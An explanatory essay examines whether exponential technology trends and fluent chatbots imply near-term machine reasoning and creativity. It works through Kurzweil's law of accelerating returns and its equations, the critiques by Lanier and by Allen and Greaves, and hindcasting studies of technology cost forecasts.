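# Exponential technology trends and whether fluent chatbots signal rapid gains in reasoning and creativity

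## The argument and its terms

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a very large number of people encountered for the first time a program that wrote grammatical, coherent prose on almost any subject. Many concluded that if a machine already writes this well, machines that reason and create must be coming soon. They often have in mind the exponential curves of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and a researcher at Google, who predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass for a human in conversation.

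Opinions still differ widely on when AI will surpass people. In October 2026 the economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, placed superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". A month later Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought it might arrive as early as 2027. The expectation that chatbots will soon reason and create is more modest than the expectation of superhuman AI, and easier to test.

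### Four steps

The argument has four steps, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Information technology improves exponentially. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), explains this by feedback: each advance makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. Records of price and performance over many decades can test the claim.
2. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are on such a curve. At the end of 2023 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, in *Be Prepared for Another Year of Exponential Growth*, described OpenAI's model GPT-4 as the latest sample from an "exponential curve". The relevant evidence comes from experiments that vary the computing power behind a model, and from repeated measurements of what successive models can do.
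3. Fluent language shows that thinking is close. Studies of the brain and of the inner workings of language models bear on this, as do tests that keep the language easy and make the problem hard.
4. Reasoning and creative thought will therefore arrive within months or years. Tests of those two abilities matter here, along with the use of AI in actual research and the record of earlier forecasts.

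Kurzweil combines several of these steps in *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners. He points out that a chatbot can write an intelligent essay on an obscure philosophical problem in about twenty seconds, which no human can do, and he attributes this to the exponential growth of computation.

A more careful defence of the inference from fluency to thought appeared soon after ChatGPT's release, in a post on the blog Jabberwocking, *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*. It argued that if a crude text-prediction program can write essays much like a person's, then human intelligence may itself rest on crude pattern matching. On that view, fluent text is close to thought because human thought was never very sophisticated. The post predicted college-level text and then "PhD-level text in a few more years". It was a reply to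 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors, who held that such programs differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language, and that they lack the capacity to explain, that is, to work out what is not the case and what could not be.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that a proper Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, should last several hours and have a judge who understands what computers can and cannot do. The judge should probe common-sense reasoning, which Kurzweil called a key problem for large language models. A few minutes of good prose would not meet this standard, although he does treat chatbots' answers as a sign that his 2029 date is on track.

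Each step of the argument can fail on its own. Computing could keep getting cheaper while language models stopped improving because data or money ran short. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument is wrong, since fluency could be a poor guide to thought and machines could still learn to reason soon in some other way, such as through training aimed directly at correct answers.

### Growth curves and doubling times

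A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Such growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every d months (its doubling time) reaches N × 2^(t/d) after t months. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil illustrates the effect by comparing thirty steps of one, which lead to 30, with thirty doublings, which lead to about a billion.

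An S-curve looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. A power law describes how an output depends on an input rather than how something grows over time. Multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The power-law column below uses the exponential column as its input, and its output doubles each time the input quadruples.

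| Period | Exponential (doubles each period) | S-curve (ceiling of 100) | Power law (input: exponential column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 32 |

Up to period 2, the exponential and the S-curve are so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By period 10, the exponential is eleven times the S-curve. A good exponential fit to early data is therefore weak evidence about where a curve ends. In the power-law column, the input grows about a thousandfold but the output grows only 32-fold, so fast growth in computing power need not mean equally fast growth in the results it produces. For language models, researchers fit power laws, called scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power.

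Growth trends can also reverse, and the computer scientist Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, offers the American space programme as a warning. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, then grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, doubling about every sixteen months. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted that NASA would take up the entire budget about six years later. Instead, its share halved within about five years.

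Quiggin objects that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology reaches its limits, but argues that a new one then takes over. For a forecast of months or years, the dispute narrows to whether the trend will last long enough for the forecast to come true, which it may do even if it must eventually end.

How long an exponential trend takes to produce a large change depends on its doubling time. A quantity that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold in two years. One that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in two years and takes three and a half years to grow 64-fold. At a doubling time of 16 months, Kurzweil's figure for the computing power a dollar buys, growth is less than threefold in two years and takes eight years to reach 64-fold. All three trends are exponential, but only the fastest would make it natural to measure large changes in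 months.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *10-year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3* did such a calculation. The commenter guessed that AI could then complete, half the time, mathematical tasks that take a person 30 minutes. Reaching 64-hour tasks would require seven doublings, which would take three and a half years at six months each, or two years and four months at the four-month rate the commenter also considered. A second commenter thought the first's guess for software tasks, one hour, was too generous. An error like that has a limited effect, because halving the starting value adds only one doubling time to the wait, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. The choice of 64 hours is harder to defend. Predicting a date requires a target as well as a growth rate, and the curve doesn't show how much growth separates a fluent chatbot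 from one that reasons well.

### How developers make a chatbot

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, which usually start out random. Training strengthens the connections that lead to correct outputs and weakens those that lead to wrong ones. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The right answer is whatever text actually comes next, so nobody has to label the collection by hand.

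A model that has only been pretrained mostly continues text. Given a request for a recipe, it may write a second request, as if continuing a page of forum posts. Developers make it behave like a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it further on requests paired with good replies, and often on people's judgements of which of two replies is better.

A later stage of training rewards correct answers directly. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1. DeepSeek gave an earlier model, V3, a set of hard problems and trained it to do more of what it had done when its answers were right and less of what it had done when they were wrong. This form of reinforcement learning needs problems whose final answers a program can check, as in much of mathematics and coding.

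Models that go through this training usually write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. Carlini mentions an old objection that a language model can only reason a fixed number of steps ahead, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Intermediate text weakens this objection, since the model can use many pieces of text to prepare one answer.

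These stages make it harder to infer thought from fluency. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, which makes it fluent, but it rewards sound reasoning only where reasoning improves the predictions. If most of a model's skill at multi-step problems came from the later training on checkable answers, its fluency would have been a poor sign of that skill. Progress should also be faster where programs can check answers, and they cannot check the originality of a poem or a philosophical essay.

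### Reasoning and creativity as things to test

Fluency is the ability to produce grammatical, coherent, natural text. Reasoning means reaching correct conclusions in several steps, including on problems unlike those seen in training. A commenter under the Jabberwocking post relayed a second-hand story in which a user asked ChatGPT to prove that the square root of 2 is rational, then that it is irrational, and ChatGPT objected to neither request. The story illustrates the difference even if it isn't true, because two equally smooth proofs of contradictory statements would show fluency but could not both show reasoning.

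The definition does not specify how a machine must reach its conclusions. This follows the Jabberwocking post, which remarks that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. We can still test for the explanation Chomsky demands by changing one assumption of a familiar problem and seeing whether the machine's answer changes as it should. Novelty is harder to check because a model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers, a fault known as contamination. A correct answer may then come from memory.

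Creativity, which is harder to define, means producing things that are both new and valuable. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added that they should be surprising, and treated creativity as a matter of degree. An idea may be new to the person who has it or new in history. It is difficult to establish whether an idea is new to a language model, because few outsiders know everything the model was trained on. Checking whether it is new in history requires searching the human record.

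Boden distinguished three ways of being creative:

- Combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.
- Exploring a style or a set of rules, as a composer does by writing a new fugue within the conventions of fugues.
- Changing the rules themselves, so that ideas become possible which nobody working in the old style could have had.

Exploring a style and changing its rules can overlap. The AI researcher Alan Bundy, commenting on her essay, gave the example of rugby. A team that finds a new tactic is exploring the game. A board that amends the laws is changing the game, but it is also exploring a larger space of possible laws, which it judges by safety and appeal to spectators. Anyone testing for rule-changing therefore has to specify which rules counted as fixed and who supplied the larger space.

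In 2010 Boden thought that programs did best at exploring a style. They could combine ideas endlessly, but a worthwhile combination requires broad knowledge and a sense of which links are meaningful. Pretraining on vast amounts of text addresses the lack of knowledge fairly directly. Judging value is a separate problem. Aesthetic standards are hard to state, vary between cultures and change over time, whereas in science, as Boden's essay notes, people can often state the criteria clearly enough for a program to apply them. Many common tests of creativity avoid part of this problem by measuring divergent thinking, the production of many varied ideas from an open prompt, which captures variety and novelty better than value.

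Carlini met the same difficulty when stating sceptics' proposed limits on language models formally. He found "LLMs can't generate new knowledge" the hardest to state, because most new things apply old ideas to different problems. In Boden's terms, that is combination, which counts as creative when the result is surprising and valuable.

### Appearing, working reliably, matching the best

People who say that AI "can reason" or "will be creative" may mean that the ability appears at all, that it works reliably, or that it matches the best humans. Each claim needs different evidence. One verified success is enough to show that an ability exists. Showing that it is reliable takes many trials. Reliability matters especially for reasoning because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step argument without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if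 the errors are independent and it never corrects them. Showing that a system matches the best humans requires comparing it with experts on the work they actually do.

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) held that AI could model all three kinds of creativity, but that this did not mean anyone would ever engineer a new Shakespeare. In an interview reported in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, Kurzweil similarly expects human-level AI in most respects by 2029, but allows that matching the top humans at screenplays or philosophical insight may take longer.

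*Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, by the AI entrepreneur Goertzel (2026), covers all three. He expected AI to produce genuinely novel art, which would show that an ability had appeared; to reason about business data well enough for firms to stake decisions on the results, which is a claim of reliability; and to contribute to mathematical problems that had defeated the best human minds. He expected the art to come from methods beyond standard language models, so success there would not by itself vindicate the chatbot argument.

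### Claims that have come due

Several years after ChatGPT's release, people can check some of the claims that followed it, though how well depends on the wording. In January 2023, the Advisor Perspectives column *AI Is Improving Faster Than Most Humans Realize* predicted that many people were "in for a shock" over the next half-decade. The prediction has a rough deadline, but almost any outcome would fit it. The Jabberwocking forecast of PhD-level text is more specific, though "PhD-level" could describe the prose of a doctoral thesis or the discovery in it.

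Kurzweil's prediction has clearer terms because he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote rules for their bet on the Turing test. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 and cited Elon Musk's shorter estimate of two years, which ran out in mid-2026. Goertzel's predictions run to the end of the calendar year.

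Carlini asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it. He had made such a mistake himself when he thought that next-word prediction could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. In March 2025, he also wrote that he would become much more sceptical of exponential improvement if no paper or product showed, within a year or two, how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

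## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The first step of the argument is the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Kurzweil (2001) set out the theory behind this claim at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* and added a small mathematical model. The essay covers the period from the first living cells to the end of the twenty-first century, but its mathematics concerns only the price of computing.

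### Feedback and a chain of S-curves

Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in any evolutionary process, the methods from one stage help create the next, so the stages get shorter. For example, he recalled in a talk for the website Edge that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. Half a century later, a designer chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail beneath them.

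Investment adds another feedback loop, because people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth must itself grow exponentially, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

A paradigm, Kurzweil's term for a particular approach to a problem, follows an S-curve. When it levels off, engineers switch to a new paradigm with an S-curve of its own, and the chain as a whole stays exponential. He counts five paradigms in computing:

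1. Electromechanical calculators, such as those behind the 1890 US census.
2. Relay-based machines, which codebreakers used in the Second World War.
3. Vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election.
4. Computers built from separate transistors, which served the first space launches.
5. Integrated circuits, or chips, whose steady shrinking gave rise to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

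Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers per $1,000, in constant dollars, across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The growth continued through four changes in the underlying technology, so its cause can't be unique to silicon chips. Kurzweil mentions that Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, instead attributed Moore's law to the industry's expectations and goals. Firms planning for the same schedule could produce a smooth curve, but this would not explain the growth in the decades before there was a chip industry.

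Four changes of paradigm are little evidence for a law. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that we should expect more because the pressure to find a successor grows as the limits of a paradigm become clear. Radios already used transistors when engineers found that they could not shrink vacuum tubes any further. But he also conceded that transport was at the top of an S-curve because, he said, improved communications had met much of the need for it. If that is right, a new paradigm arrives only where demand continues and a candidate is nearly ready, and the S-curve otherwise stays flat.

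Kurzweil anticipated the objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits colonise a new habitat. He replied that technological evolution draws on two resources with no near limit. One is its own growing order, meaning the better tools available at each stage. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy limit computation, but placed that limit beyond this century. His reply leaves out money, although rising spending drives one of his two loops and spending cannot grow faster than the economy for ever.

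### The model

The model starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. W is "world knowledge", which here means only knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Here dW/dt is the speed at which W grows. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = k·W, where k = C1·C2. Knowledge always grows by the same proportion per unit of time, so the solution is an exponential:

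W(t) = W0·e^(kt)

W0 is the knowledge at the start. The doubling time, 0.69/k, never changes. In Kurzweil's data, however, it had shortened, so he added a third quantity, N, for total spending on computation, and let it grow exponentially at its own rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c·N(t)·W, where N(t) = N0·e^(gt)

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge at any moment is c·N(t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is

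W(t) = W0·exp[(c·N0/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, with one exponential inside another.

Kurzweil's essay gives a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises linearly. The rate doubles between year 10 and year 20 and doubles again by year 40, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential doubles at regular intervals. The printed formula therefore does not solve Kurzweil's equation, and in the long run it understates the growth his assumptions imply.

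Under this equation, if spending stopped growing, the growth rate c·N would stay at its last value and W would keep growing, but only as a plain exponential. If spending fell by half, the growth rate would also fall by half.

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century machines, and this one does have the double-exponential form:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

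| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Under his formula, $1,000 buys that capacity late in 2023, in line with the date in his essay. As he pointed out, a large error in the brain estimate would move the date by only a few years. At the formula's growth rate for 2023, a tenfold error would move it by about three years.

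Kurzweil's measure changes in 2000, when his forecast begins. From then on, he counts the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he estimated to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. By his own reckoning, that difference equals about six years of progress.

The acceleration is also very gradual, since the growth rate in the formula takes about 57 years to double. If growth had stayed at its 2000 rate, computing would have reached the formula's 2023 level about three and a half years after 2023. Over a few years, the formula's double exponential is therefore almost the same as an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil later gave a doubling time of sixteen months, which is slower than the formula gives for any year since about 1992.

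### The strength of the feedback

In the basic model, without growing expenditure, doubling the stock of knowledge exactly doubles the speed of discovery. A more general equation drops this assumption:

dW/dt = c·W^p

The exponent p measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up discovery. Kurzweil's model has p = 1. If p is 1/2, doubling the stock of knowledge makes discovery only 41% faster. If p is 2, it makes discovery four times as fast. Each case in the table starts at W = 1, with c = 1.

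| Time | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite at time 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | – |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

Each doubling of W takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is below 1, the doublings get slower, and W eventually grows as a power of time (as t² when p is 1/2). If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. All three cases have positive feedback, so feedback alone is not enough to make growth exponential.

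Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, a view he repeated in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasons that innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. For example, if a better circuit technology and a better processor design each improve computing power by some factor, the total improvement is the product of the two factors.

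The roboticist Hans Moravec had already built a model on that idea in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He set V equal to e^W, so that each added unit of knowledge, W, multiplies computing power, V. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, even without feedback. If computers create all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V². This is the p = 2 case, in which V becomes infinite at a definite date.

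In mathematics, a singularity involves a growth rate that goes to infinity, as Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains. No real machine can be infinitely fast, so if a forecast predicts infinite speed by some date, one of its assumptions must fail before then. Kurzweil uses the word differently. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see.

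Knowledge may also become harder to find as it accumulates, which would lower p. Suppose that V grows as W^a, and that each unit of computing yields new knowledge in proportion to W^(−b). Then p = a − b. Kurzweil's point about multiplying innovations is a reason to think that a is greater than 1. But his model sets a to 1 and b to zero, and the essay's mathematics does not test the choice of b. Together, these assumptions are conservative only if b is less than a − 1.

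A century of price data can't determine p, because spending rose over the same period. If p = 1/2 and spending grows exponentially at rate g, the extra money compensates for discoveries becoming harder, and W settles into exponential growth at rate 2g. If W starts out growing more slowly than that, its doubling time shortens along the way, as it did in Kurzweil's data. Diminishing returns can thus produce the pattern that he attributes to accelerating returns. If spending levelled off, growth would stay exponential with p = 1 but slow to a power law with p = 1/2. Estimating p therefore requires comparing results with effort, as studies of research productivity do.

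### The software of intelligence

V and W describe cheap computing and the knowledge of how to make it. Neither measures reasoning or creativity, and Kurzweil doesn't claim otherwise. He wrote in the 2001 essay that brain-scale hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability, which he defined broadly to include artistic aptitude, creativity and responding appropriately to emotion. Such ability also needs the right "software", by which he meant the organisation and content of the computing resources. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said it was generally accepted that the hardware would arrive, but more controversial that the software would.

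Kurzweil expected some of this software to come from machines that read. Developers would train neural networks, along with other methods, to understand language and model the knowledge in documents. By the second decade of the century, computers would read on their own, and people could have them read all the world's literature.

Kurzweil found copying the design of the brain the most compelling route. Researchers would scan a frozen brain one thin slice at a time and, from about 2030, send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. The researchers would work out what each region does and write programs that do the same, without reproducing every connection. His main example was Lloyd Watts's software model of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, which could pick out one speaker against background noise.

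He thought the task manageable because the genome is small. He estimated that it holds about a billion bytes, or roughly 100 million without repetition, while a full description of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions. The brain's initial design must therefore be compact, and learning and self-organisation must supply the rest.

Chatbots have followed the reading route much more closely than the brain-scanning route, since pretraining needs a great deal of text but no brain scan. Pretraining also fits Kurzweil's 2001 description of self-organising methods such as neural networks. He valued these methods because they can become complex without the fragility of hand-written rules, but said they were no easy short cut to intelligence.

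Kurzweil expected brain-scale hardware to be available for $1,000 by 2020 and the software to match it around 2030. He estimated that the price-performance of processors doubled every year, while the productivity of software development doubled about every six years. Over a decade, those rates would make the price-performance of hardware about a thousand times better and programmers about three times as productive.

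In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still attributes the falling price of computing to feedback. In interviews, he credits computation for how quickly language models write essays but calls common-sense reasoning a key problem. These remarks are compatible with his 2001 position that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. People who infer from the hardware curve that reasoning will follow within months overlook the need for more than computing power. Kurzweil himself gave software a slower curve and a later date than hardware.

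### Lanier on quantity and quality

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that software was on such a curve. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) agreed that computing was becoming exponentially cheaper, but complained that programmers were not writing much better software as a result. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching, but in 2000 the indexing ran overnight on a far faster laptop. He had more data to index, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

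Part of the trouble is mathematical, because for many problems doubling the size more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the size, a machine a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about 32 times as large in the same time. Lanier also called software brittle, because a small incompatibility can make it fail altogether, and argued that old code accumulates until it hampers every later change. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

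In his reply, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old personal computer. He said software responds slowly because users keep asking it to do more. He pointed to speech recognition, where a $5,000 program in 1985 had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program could follow continuous speech and had a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

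Those figures amount to 10,000 times as many words per dollar in sixteen years, a doubling about every fourteen months. Kurzweil estimated that software productivity doubles far more slowly, every six years. He based this on his experience managing programmers, where three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. The apparent speed of software progress depends heavily on whether the measure is the product or the work of making it. Software was improving by either measure, so Lanier's gloomiest remarks went too far. But Kurzweil's own estimate supports Lanier's main point, that better hardware doesn't bring equally fast progress in programming.

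Lanier also questioned Kurzweil's evidence, asking in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether he was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier noted that a pessimist could plot a decline in space exploration from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the then-recent failures of Mars missions. Kurzweil answered that adding more points made his trends clearer, and asked whether any calculating device from around 1901 offered better value than those of 2001.

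This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can look up another machine's price and speed and add it to the chart. It does not help with another chart Lanier had seen in Kurzweil's slides, which ran from the Cambrian explosion, a burst of animal evolution, to modern inventions. No measurement like price or speed determines which events belong on that chart, so the choice of milestones could make progress appear to accelerate.

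The best-known number in Kurzweil's essay is his prediction that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He assumed that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade and that this doubling itself speeds up. A steady doubling each decade would give about 15,000 years. Both figures are hard to check because people can't count paradigm shifts the way they count calculations per second.

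Lanier also argued that the exponential processes in the history of life had been local and bounded. Dinosaurs competed to be larger, for example, but extrapolating that trend would have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. Kurzweil replied that greater size may or may not benefit an animal, whereas better price-performance always benefits a technology. His reply gives a reason to expect lasting demand for cheaper computing, but it doesn't show that engineers will always be able to supply it.

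Kurzweil thought that specialists underestimate exponential growth because they are too close to the difficulties of their work. He recalled that biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and expected the whole to take centuries. If annual output doubles every year from that start, the work takes between thirteen and fourteen years, and about half of it is done in the last year. The example shows how badly a linear forecast can fail. But the genome project had a fixed amount of text to transcribe, and the pursuit of machine reasoning has no comparable known endpoint.

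### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not for a very long time. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes their case against Kurzweil's date of 2045 in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get this software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously.

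Allen and Greaves expected the opposite. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's neural structure is getting harder to understand "as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation. They called this the "complexity brake". It corresponds to a value of b well above zero in the equation for p. If b is large enough, p falls below 1, and progress slows to a power law even though every discovery still helps with the next.

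They also doubted that better scans would be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not by itself enable anyone to simulate its flight.

Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. He also denied proposing to simulate a brain without understanding it. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said that researchers need to understand how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and can then use the methods they find to guide the design of intelligent systems. The two sides agreed that this understanding was necessary but disagreed about how quickly it would come.

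Kurzweil's argument from the genome is relevant to that disagreement. If a compact design generates the brain's variety through learning and chance, researchers do not need to catalogue every variation to understand the design. But the size of the genome limits only the length of the design, and even a short program can be very hard to decipher.

Language models are built from scratch, so their developers can improve them without first explaining the brain. Slower progress in neuroscience therefore does not directly slow them down. For their progress to slow, AI research itself would have to get harder, with each gain in ability requiring more computing power, data or ingenuity than the last.

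## What long-run technology data show

Kurzweil fitted his curve to machines whose prices he already knew. Hindcasting is a stricter test of exponential trends as a forecasting method. An analyst uses only the data up to some past year to forecast the years that followed, then compares the forecast with what happened. Researchers have done this for dozens of technologies, most of them unrelated to computing.

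### Forecasting the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, including general versions of Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the general version of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aeroplanes, cost follows a power law of cumulative production, so each doubling of the total ever made cuts the cost by the same percentage.

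Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Errors grew with the length of the forecast and varied far more between technologies than between formulas. Information technologies improved faster than the others but followed the same kind of curve. A formula that combined time with production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

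Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every three years, then the cost falls by 20% every three years, which is the kind of steady decline Moore's law predicts. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict a slowdown in cost declines, while Moore's law would not. A trend that looks automatic may therefore depend on people continuing to make and buy more.

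Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such forecasts. They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the natural logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. Shocks accumulate, because one bad year raises the starting point for every later year. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, then

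expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in the logarithm of the cost. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from errors in estimating the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The first fraction corrects for having to estimate K.

Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correlation parameter, θ, and found that 0.63 matched the errors well. For a long record, the expected squared error becomes K² × A/(1 + θ²), where

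A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

They applied this to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The drift was −0.10, K was 0.15 and m was 33. For a forecast to 2030, τ is 17, so τ + τ²/m is 25.8 and A is about 66. Dividing A by 1.40 and multiplying by K², or 0.0225, gives a squared error of 1.07. The typical error is therefore 1.03 on the log scale, or a factor of 2.8 in cost in either direction. The table shows the same calculation for shorter periods.

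| Years after 2013 | Central forecast per watt | Range within one typical error | Chance that the price is above its 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | 5% |

Even with a steady long-run downward trend, the price has only a three-in-four chance of falling over one year. Over 17 years, it is very likely to fall, but how far is uncertain.

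Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, but it can still be easier to forecast when they will reach a given cost. Transistor costs fell by about 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with a K of 0.24. By the same formula, a ten-year forecast of transistor costs is typically off by about a factor of three. That is only 2.3 years of progress for transistors, whereas the typical error for solar panels is about seven years of progress.

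These results cover only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting in the 1960s could not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the remaining 53, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few forecasts ran that long. The study supports extrapolating an established trend in unit cost for several years, with a wide margin of error. It doesn't test predictions of when a new ability will appear, because an ability has no unit cost to plot.

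### Trends that stopped and trends that continued

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on S-curves, uses the airspeed record as an example of a trend that levelled off. Aircraft went through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor. Kurzweil's chain of paradigms describes the earlier progress well, but the chain ended while faster aircraft were still physically possible.

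Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, levelled off while computing as a whole kept improving. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that circuits ran twice as fast each time chip density doubled, because electrons had less far to travel. A fast personal computer then ran at about 1.5 gigahertz, or 1.5 billion cycles per second. Doubling every two years would have brought that to nearly 770 gigahertz by 2019, when Apple's $5,000 iMac Pro ran at 3.2 gigahertz.

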